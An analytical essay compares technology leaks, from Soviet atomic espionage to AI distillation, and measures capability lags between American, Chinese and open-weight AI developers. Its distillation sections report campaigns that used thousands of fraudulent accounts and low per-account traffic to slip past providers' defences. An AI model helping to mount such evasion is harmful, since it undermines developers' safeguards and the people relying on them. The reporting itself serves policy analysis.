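The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks that without spies the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, six or seven years after the United States instead of four. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet Union 18 months or more. Holloway also reports that Soviet teams found over 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in defeated Germany, which Kurchatov thought saved about a year. That stock of material may therefore have saved half as much time as the espionage.

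The early hydrogen bomb design that Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union did not work, so the United States and the Soviet Union each had to find a better one. The Soviet lag was still a year shorter than it had been for the atomic bomb. By then the Soviet Union had its own laboratories, reactors and experienced bomb designers, and these probably did more to close the gap than any leaked document.

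The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years but did not stop the Soviet nuclear programme. It had only about nine bombs at the end of 1946 and about 170 by 1949, so it took years to turn its lead in knowledge into military power. It also lacked the will to start another war. Pimpale's test for a decisive strategic advantage requires both the power and the will, so the United States did not meet it.

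The Americans did not know how close the Soviets were to a bomb. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953. The surprise pushed the Americans to go faster, and in January 1950 President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. The leak helped end the American monopoly sooner and so sped up an arms race, much as the models of close races predict.

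### From factories and bombs to AI

Leaks as slow as those Mansfield measured would leave AI followers dangerously far behind. A year's delay would mean a gap of about 14 points on Epoch AI's index, before the follower had spent any time using the information. So far, AI developers have followed each other more quickly. Rivals responded to OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months, while Mansfield's imitators might have taken years. Software needs no new factory for each product, and AI researchers have much more of their training and literature in common than researchers at chemical firms did.

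A new training method may not leak as quickly as a new product. Customers can use an AI system without seeing how its developer trained it, so the method is more like one of Mansfield's processes than a machine that a rival can buy and dismantle. But engineers who change employers still take what they know with them, as Slater did.

Computing power limits developers who copy a rival's AI, as plutonium limited the Soviets. A developer that learns a rival's training method still needs enough chips to train with, and leaks don't supply those. Stealing a trained model's parameters is different from stealing a bomb design, because the parameters are the finished product. The thief needs only enough chips to run the model, which takes far fewer than training it did, and so avoids most of a delay like the Soviets' four years.

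Followers also need skill of their own. Mansfield noticed that firms and countries that did a lot of research were quicker to adopt what others had invented, and he thought one purpose of research was to keep a "window" on the outside world. Western Europe's factories and the Soviet hydrogen bomb fit this pattern. It suggests that leaks will do much more to keep the leading AI developers close to one another in capability than to help a company or country without serious AI research. A world with five evenly matched developers could still be very unequal for everyone else, as the world was in 1913.

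None of these cases includes the feedback that worried Yudkowsky. Steam engines and the engineers who read the Cornish journal both helped to make better steam engines, but the process took decades, and people had to do the inventing. Atomic bombs can't help to design better ones, so the American lead in 1945 did little to speed up American research, and a follower four years behind could catch up at its own pace. An AI developer with a four-year lead could spend those years using its systems to help extend the lead.

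## Measured gaps between AI developers

Most AI developers trail the leader by months, and the top few trail one another by weeks or even days. These lags are much shorter than those between Mansfield's firms or between the first two nuclear powers. But the figures depend heavily on which test a researcher picks, and the lag in time can stay short while the gap in capability grows.

### Counting the days

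To measure a lag, a researcher picks an index of AI ability, looks up the follower's score, and finds the first day the leader had a model that scored at least as high. The lag is the number of days since then.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the parameters of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Kimi scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model and its score hadn't changed, but it was now 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model. A figure from just after a release therefore understates the typical lag, and one from just before the next release overstates it.

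Small errors in the scores become large errors in the gap measured in days, because the leading scores rise in jumps. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 157.3, which puts it 133 days behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Even if all of OpenAI's scores were exact, the 90 percent range for Kimi K3's score, 154.7 to 159.7, would correspond to a gap of 217 days at the bottom and 84 at the top.

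The choice of index can matter even more. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model of January 2025, 130 days behind, but on Epoch AI's scores it was 34 days behind. The whole difference depends on whether R1 was better than OpenAI's first reasoning models, from September 2024. It was better on Epoch AI's index, so the earliest model as good as R1 was OpenAI's o1, from December. The forum post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* also found that the curve of lags over time looks quite different on the two organisations' indexes.

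### Why a lag looks backward

Kimi's 93-day lag is the time since Anthropic reached Moonshot's current level. Nobody can yet say how long Moonshot will take to catch up to where Anthropic is now. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 368 on the index Raschka used. If the first open-weight model to reach 368 appears in May 2027, the lag at that level will have been six months, rather than the three months one would have expected from the December figure.

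When a leader speeds up, the lag starts to grow only once followers reach the levels the leader passed after speeding up. The capability gap shows the change earlier, but it depends more on how the index is scaled.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The leading American companies have similar scores on general tests. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166. By Raschka's dates, Argon came out 42 days after Fable 5.1, or 29 days counting from Argon's limited release to partners.

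On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. That was five points above the old record, or about four months' progress at the usual 14 points a year. By 17 November Epoch AI had found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. OpenAI can't have copied Fable 5.2 and trained a new model in about a week, so both companies must have been working on their improvements for some time, though earlier leaks may have helped keep them on similar paths.

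The near-tie also hid a large difference. Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools, researching data centres and planning experiments. In October, each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each of eleven tasks. Staff then compared the results with the standard they expect of colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent each (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

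A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. If the grading was the same in both rounds, OpenAI's new model was no better at this work than its old one, even though it scored several points higher on the index. Neither model met the employee standard on any task.

This is a small test of one organisation's work, and a broader one gives the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields that include chip design, biology, law and finance, but finds it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar profile. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, it set a record of 170 on the mathematics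 version of Epoch AI's index but scored 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

The gap between these companies may therefore vary from one ability to another. If Yudkowsky was right about recursivity, the abilities that matter most are those that help build the next AI, such as software engineering and planning experiments. A company that leads in these could be further ahead than a tie on a general index suggests.

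### Closed and open-weight models

Epoch AI has measured the lag of open-weight models twice with its general index. In October 2025, it put the lag at an average of three months, or about 7 points. For the period since January 2026, it put the lag at four months and 8 points.

Epoch AI re-estimates old scores when it updates the index, so the slightly larger figure may not show that the gap widened. In 2025 it compared a 7-point gap to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its September 2026 data, those two models are 2.9 points apart.

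Raschka's figures, which all use one version of one index, show no steady trend.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

On 3 December, the best American open-weight model was Ergo, which was 177 days behind. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of Ergo.

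The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where it matters because anyone can download these models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October Mantell and Stewart reported for Epoch AI that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months. AISI counted back from each model's release, while Epoch AI counted back from October, and some of Epoch AI's scores rest on only a few tests, so its figure doesn't show that the gap had widened again.

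Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to using one set of tests for the whole period. People design a benchmark to separate the models of its day, but developers improve on it until nearly every good model scores close to the maximum. The measured gap then disappears, even if some models are still more capable. They therefore divided the history of language models into three eras, early scaling, reasoning and agentic, and chose different benchmarks for each. For early scaling, they compared Meta's Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on short word problems, general knowledge questions and small programming exercises.

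Researchers found that the gap between AI developers moves in cycles. A leading company makes a research advance and pulls ahead by releasing a much better model. The others then work out what it did, reproduce it and catch up. The time open-weight models took to match the first closed model of an era halved with each new era.

This is the most direct support in these measurements for Hanson's view that leaks limit a lead, but it rests on only two comparisons between three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues had to choose the models and benchmarks partly by taste. More importantly, they measured how long followers took to match the *first* closed model of each era. Leaders keep improving after that model, and if they improve faster in each new era, followers can match the first model sooner and still be as far behind the best one as before.

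### American and Chinese developers

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap overlaps with the last one, but this one also covers Chinese models whose parameters are private. The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026 and lists some of the models that set a Chinese record.

| Chinese model | Release | First American model at that level | Lag at release | Gap to the best American model that day |
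|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1 | 34 days | 3.0 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | o3 | 204 days | 4.2 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5 | 173 days | 6.9 points |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 140 days | 7.7 points |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 159 days | 8.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 days | 5.2 points |

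Twelve Chinese models set records from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3, and on average they came out 157 days behind, a little over five months.

Between November 2025 and May 2026, Chinese developers' lag behind American developers fell from 204 to 159 days, while the capability gap almost doubled, from 4.2 to 8.2 points. Chinese developers were reaching old American levels sooner, but American companies had improved faster in the meantime. Whether China was catching up or falling behind therefore depends on which measure is used.

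Newspapers mostly quote percentages, which are even harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026. It had been 9 percent in May and averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent.

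Then Artificial Analysis revised its main index, which is separate from the one Raschka used. At the end of October it added real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning problems and more private tests. 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?") that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one, with a score of 47. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62. No Chinese model was in the top ten. Newer American models may account for part of Kimi's fall, since Fable 5.2 came out five days after Kimi K3.1 Pro, but 祁 attributes it mainly to the new tests.

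A score of 47 is 28 percent below 65, but the gap had not necessarily grown ninefold since China Daily's report, because the same two models can differ more on a harder test. They might score 95 and 92 on an easy test, a difference of 3 percent, and 65 and 47 on a hard one. Developers can also tune a model to tests they have seen, which is more difficult when the tests are private. 祁, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the new version is fairer because it gives more weight to long pieces of work and less to answering questions.

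祁 also reports that, by Epoch AI's long-run average, China lags the US by about seven months, though the gap was at times closer to four. This average is probably a better guide than any single month's percentage.

### Models that stay inside the companies

All these figures compare released models. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

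If, for example, Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working for three months before releasing it, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for one month, Kimi's true lag would be about four months instead of 64 days. Moonshot may also have better models that it hasn't released. But a company that worries about the safety of its best model will probably hold it back for longer than a company that is trying to catch up, and in that case the public figures understate the lag.

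The error could become much larger if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped releasing their best models. The public frontier would stop advancing, and followers would seem to catch up within months. But the two companies could keep using those models in their own research, and the real gap might be growing faster than ever. Rivals would also be unable to study the models or train on their answers. A shrinking public lag is therefore weak evidence against a winner-take-all outcome unless outsiders can also see the companies' unreleased models.

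### How much of the gap is know-how

Leaks can close only the part of a gap that comes from know-how. Another part comes from training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the two.

They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

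log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The period term captures progress that all developers share, such as published methods. The developer term captures what one company consistently does better than others with the same compute, its "secret sauce". The rest is specific to the individual model.

The compute term means that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. If a follower scores 70 percent, a leader with the same know-how and ten times the compute should score about 84 percent. Even a leak of everything the leader knows would not narrow this gap, because the follower already knows it.

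To explain how the frontier advanced, Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The score rose from 30 to 85 percent, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds, while compute grew about 5,000-fold.

| Source of the change | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's secret sauce | +0.3 |
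| The individual model | −1.3 |

The parts don't add up to 2.5 because of rounding. Compute alone more than accounts for the improvement. The last row is negative because GPT-4.5 performed worse for its compute than OpenAI's models usually did. Overall, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute.

Know-how matters much more below the frontier. Among the main developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent on the test fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developers' private know-how contributed about equally to the drop. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective over the whole period. The differences between developers were larger. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got about 2.3 times as much. Models from the same developer also varied widely.

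This suggests that leaks mainly help followers cheaply reach capability levels the leader has already passed. They would do less to help a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips reach the frontier.

The 80 to 90 percent figure is hard to apply directly to today's gaps. It describes how the frontier rose over two years, which reveals little about what separates two rivals in the same month. The top companies also keep their training compute secret, so Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates for many leading closed models. The main pattern holds without those estimates, but leaving them out also removes the largest closed models.

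The study is also too imprecise to show how much secret sauce the leading companies had. Its estimate for OpenAI is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so OpenAI could have had almost none or a great deal. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are no more precise.

Most importantly, Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. This omission removes the clearest recent case of a lead that came from know-how. When they added ten reasoning models back in, compute became less dominant at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Using 5,000 times more compute also takes know-how, because engineers have to keep very large numbers of chips working together for months, but in the equation, the result counts as an effect of compute.

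The recent rankings also show that chips aren't enough without skill, though compute probably limits how far a skilled follower can go. In August 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155.2 on Epoch AI's index and xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 156.2, both about six months behind OpenAI. Both companies have huge data centres and no export controls to get around, yet they were behind Moonshot's Kimi K3. Amazon, one of the world's largest providers of computing power, was 177 days behind with Ergo.

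### The supply of chips

That limit may soon tighten for Chinese developers. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

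The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. This is Moonshot's own worst-case forecast, and licences or Chinese-made chips may reduce the effect.

Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the leader at release as before. The lag grows by a day each day between releases, so its average is the lag at release plus half the time between releases. If Moonshot's major models keep coming out 64 days behind, the average lag is about five months with six months between releases and about eight months with a year between them. A model trained on fewer chips would probably also be further behind at release. Other Chinese companies will release models in some of the time between Moonshot's, but any that rent chips abroad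 are subject to the same rule.

Better methods can make up for some missing chips, as DeepSeek showed, and leaks could supply a few of those methods. But 祁 points out that training needs more and more compute, which is hard to avoid. To learn long tasks, such as repairing a large program, a model has to attempt them repeatedly in a real or simulated software environment. Every attempt takes computing time, which leaks can't supply.

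## Learning from a rival's model outputs

A developer short of chips can save some computing time through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a rival's model. This requires only access to a product the rival sells, not a departing employee or a stolen file. American companies say Chinese developers have done it on a huge scale without permission. It is much harder to establish how much the Chinese models gained from it.

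### What a model's answers can teach

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. Strictly, distillation means training a student model to match all of a teacher model's probabilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that people now also use the word for training on the text the teacher writes, which is usually all a customer can see. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might put 97 percent on Canberra and 2 percent on Sydney, but the text shows only "Canberra". The student therefore needs more examples to learn the same thing, but a rival can buy millions of them.

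*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains where in training these examples are useful. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across much of the public internet. In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate especially good solutions to problems. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts problems itself, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. A rival's answers fit most naturally into the imitation step, but the rival's model can also write text for the first step, remove errors from training data, or mark the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can mark arithmetic, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large piece of software still works after being translated into another programming language.

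Many American developers hide the reasoning their models produce before answering, because rivals could learn so much by imitating it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, that Google probably stopped showing Gemini's reasoning for this purpose. He also says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.

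A rival model's answers also don't include the environments in which a model practises long tasks. The rival's model can help write broken programs to repair and tests to check the repairs, but the follower still has to build and run the environments.

### What American companies have reported

Nearly all the figures come from companies that sell the models and compete with the developers they accuse.

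The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House of Representatives committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of finding new ways around OpenAI's defences.

Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says it identified the three developers with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had observed. In June it also accused Alibaba.

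| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking other models' answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic dated the Alibaba exchanges to the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June, two months after it had described its new defences. The defences had therefore not stopped the leak by then, although the larger count may partly reflect better detection. The exchanges averaged about 640,000 a day, but only about 26 a day for each of almost 25,000 accounts, which might look like ordinary use.

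Other companies have published less. CNAS reports that Google described one campaign of over 100,000 prompts without saying who was behind it. Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told a House hearing in April 2026 that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies.

The US government largely accepted the companies' account. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. ASIS, a security industry association, reports that the White House science office issued a memorandum the next day. In it, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, argued that distillation lets foreign developers release products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

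In September, American companies warned the authorities again. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that direct collection of model outputs may be simple enough to stop, but that it is harder to stop developers from buying records of other people's conversations with the models. China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI.

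The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, published the fullest collection of the evidence, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, in October 2026. SCSP gathered the companies' disclosures and public evidence that Chinese state bodies use the models. It did not count any exchanges itself, and it describes Anthropic's numbers as allegations that nobody has independently verified. It reports a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. The minimums in the table add up to 45.35 million exchanges. SCSP's lower total matches Anthropic's rounded February figure of 16 million plus Alibaba's 28.8 million.

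SCSP also estimated the gap between American and Chinese models by eye from a chart of Epoch AI's index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by November 2025. OpenAI was already complaining about distillation while the gap tripled. As SCSP says, scores like these can't distinguish the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering.

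### How much a student model gains

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 contains the closest thing to a controlled test. DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a medium-sized model from Alibaba. One copy learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, while the other imitated about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The scores below are for a mathematics contest for strong American school students (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

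| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Student, trained on R1's solutions | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Share of the gap closed | 78% | 47% | 43% |

The last row corresponds to *c* in the copying formula, (1 − *c*)*g*. Copying closed between two-fifths and four-fifths of the gap and took much less computing than the reinforcement learning. But the student saw the teacher's full working, which a rival normally can't see. The experiment is also nearly two years old and covers short problems with clear answers rather than the long tasks on which developers now compete.

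Smaller student models learn less from a teacher's outputs. In the scores Epoch AI reproduces from the same work, a student with 7 billion parameters reached 93 percent on MATH but only 49 percent on GPQA. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34 percent on GPQA, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Small models seem to learn methods for solving mathematics problems more easily than broad knowledge.

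Epoch AI mainly asked whether distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times" but doesn't close it.

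Under the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted, a follower scoring 70 percent would rise to roughly 79 percent if distillation were worth a fourfold increase in compute. A leader with ten times the follower's compute would score roughly 84 percent. The equation doesn't cover reasoning models, which probably gain more from imitation, at least at first.

Training a leading Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, would show how much distillation helped, but nobody has done this. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science, mathematics and programming, and do worse on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce that pattern, but so could a decision to spend scarce chips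 on the most useful skills.

### Whether Chinese developers depend on it

CNAS infers that distillation brings a large gain because the developers went to so much trouble to do it. It argues that competitive and technically skilled firms would be making a serious mistake if distillation weren't worth the effort. CNAS also cites a researcher at Fudan University who said Chinese companies must stop relying on "shortcuts", and it points out that China has no large industry selling expert-written training data.

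The effort may show only that the answers were worth their low price. CNAS quotes an estimate by Lambert that the 16 million exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). At $15 per million tokens, roughly what Anthropic then charged for text from its mid-range model, they would cost $2 million to $6 million. A developer might be willing to pay that for a modest improvement.

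The number of exchanges is also clearly a poor guide to how strong a developer's model will be. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report and DeepSeek for less than 1 percent. Yet Moonshot, with about a quarter as many exchanges as MiniMax, later released the record-setting Kimi K3, and Zhipu set a Chinese record in April without appearing on Anthropic's list. These developers may have used other companies' models or escaped detection.

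Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had argued that Chinese developers use it during reinforcement learning and that its importance is growing. Lambert replied that the strongest American models are too expensive to use that way and grade answers too unreliably to help much. In his view, distillation mainly supplies the first examples for a model to imitate, often about a million, before a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning. It helps most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

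Lambert adds that the best model is often not the best teacher. Projects that publish their whole training method have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works better. If so, withholding the newest model would do less to stop distillation than it seems, because rivals could still train on the outputs of older models already on sale. It would still make it harder for rivals to copy skills that only the newest model has.

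*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further and argues that cutting off access would not greatly hamper Chinese developers. Most of the large gains come from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that this can work without any examples to imitate, although the resulting model was less efficient and somewhat odd. The hard parts are building varied environments and marking answers reliably, and a rival's outputs supply neither. American developers pay human experts billions of dollars for worked solutions. The author thinks Chinese developers copy models instead because it is cheaper, although China has plenty of experts too. The author works at Zyphra, an AI company that trains on other models' outputs, and so also has an interest in the question.

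That alternative may already be appearing. In *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, Lambert recalls visiting Chinese developers in April with Florian Brand, of the AI company Prime Intellect. Both were struck by how little outside data the developers seemed to buy. By July the two were hearing of new Chinese data companies and of developers wanting to buy from them, though Brand was wary of taking what the developers had said at face value.

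Anthropic disagrees, saying that these developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The company may be right, but it gives no measurement of the gain, and the claim supports the export controls it has long argued for. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) discussed the question again with Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, and wrote that both were very uncertain about where AI is heading.

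On current evidence, distillation probably makes catching up faster and cheaper, especially for new skills, but it isn't the main reason Chinese developers have stayed close. The experiment on R1 shows that a student model can gain a lot from a good teacher model, but not that a developer with its own reinforcement learning would need one to make progress.

### If American companies slowed down

The measured lag can't show how much Chinese progress depends on American progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down to work on safety. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a US-derived part, which comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning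 staff and the use of American models as assistants.

Some of the causes that people give for China's success are homegrown, and others depend on American technology. In the July podcast, Lambert and Brand credited three homegrown causes: small teams devoted to a single model, low costs, and having few customers to serve. They also thought Chinese developers had far more chips than before. Some of those chips are Chinese, and Meituan says it trained its latest LongCat model entirely on domestic chips. Others are American chips that developers smuggled in or used abroad.

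Suppose American companies stop improving at their current level, 5 index points ahead, and Chinese developers are advancing at 14 points a year. The table shows how long the Chinese developers would take to catch up, depending on how much of their speed comes from distillation.

| Share of Chinese progress that comes from distillation | Time to draw level, distillation continues | Time to draw level, distillation stops |
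|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 months | 5 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 9 months |
| 80% | 4 months | 21 months |

If Lambert and the author at Zyphra are right, the true case is nearer the top row, and stopping distillation would gain American companies only a few weeks. If Anthropic is right, it might gain them many months. Even the larger figures are probably too high, because Chinese developers would replace some of the lost answers with work by human experts. Distillation would stop helping Chinese developers once they caught up, because they would have little left to learn from American models.

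tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because its influence is plausibly large and it is comparatively easy to fix. Other parts of the American lead may last longer. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues for the research group Forethought that America's real advantage is about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months of research, and that slowing down therefore looks affordable. If distillation narrows a gap of that size only a few times over, as Epoch AI guesses, a good part of the advantage would survive even if the copying continued.

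### A leak that the leader can close

Epoch AI's analysis supports Hanson on one point, which is that distillation mostly helps the weaker developer, because a strong model has little to learn from a weak model's outputs. Many other leaks run in both directions. A leading developer can read a follower's papers and hire its staff, so these leaks may help both sides equally and leave the gap unchanged. Distillation does not directly help a follower overtake the leader, but a follower that has caught up cheaply has more left to spend on its own discoveries.

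The leak can also start quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Most of the leak delay therefore comes from the follower training its own model, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months.

But the leak begins only when the leader puts a model on sale. Hanson expected leaks to occur naturally, but a company can prevent this one by not selling the model, or by selling it only to customers it trusts. Suppose a follower depends entirely on distillation and needs three months to train, while the leader progresses at 14 points a year. If the leader releases its model immediately, the follower will be 3.5 points behind. If the leader first uses the model privately for six months, the follower will be nine months and 10.5 points behind.

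As long as several companies have similarly capable models, no one company can stop followers from learning from model outputs. A follower can use another company's model, and companies that sell access want the revenue. The same models are also available through cloud providers, whose privacy promises may prevent the developer from seeing who is collecting answers. Once one Chinese developer has distilled a skill into an open-weight model, others can learn it from that model without using an American company's model.

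These alternatives disappear when one developer is far ahead, which is the situation Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about. No other company then sells a model as good, and the leader may earn more from using its model for research than from selling it. Distillation therefore limits inequality best among companies that are already close and competing for customers, and it would probably become less effective just when one of them was about to pull away.

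### Restricting distillation or licensing it

Anthropic's main argument for restriction is that a model trained on another model's outputs is unlikely to inherit its safeguards. A model might learn from Claude how to write software without learning to refuse help with a cyberattack, and an open-weight release would then spread that ability to everyone. CNAS adds a military concern, citing a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, which has worked on a system powered by DeepSeek. Restriction could also give the leading developer more time for safety work, if it chose to use its lead that way.

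Restrictions meant to stop distillers also burden other customers. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and startups because distillers had often posed as them. Closer monitoring by cloud providers would weaken the privacy that their business customers pay for.

The Zyphra author sees no difference in kind between Chinese developers learning from American models and American developers learning from paid human experts, though the experts agreed to the arrangement. For SCSP, the key distinction is whether the learning is authorised, since developers everywhere distil their own models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers in turn now build products on Chinese open models.

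Western companies are not allowed to distil American models, so they get American capabilities indirectly, through Chinese models. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital says this makes little sense and that Western developers should be able to distil the American models lawfully. Sequoia has a financial interest in the change, since cheaper models would help many of the companies that a firm like it invests in. Thompson (2026) takes a similar position in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, arguing that the leading American companies will be fine and that the United States needs its own open models.

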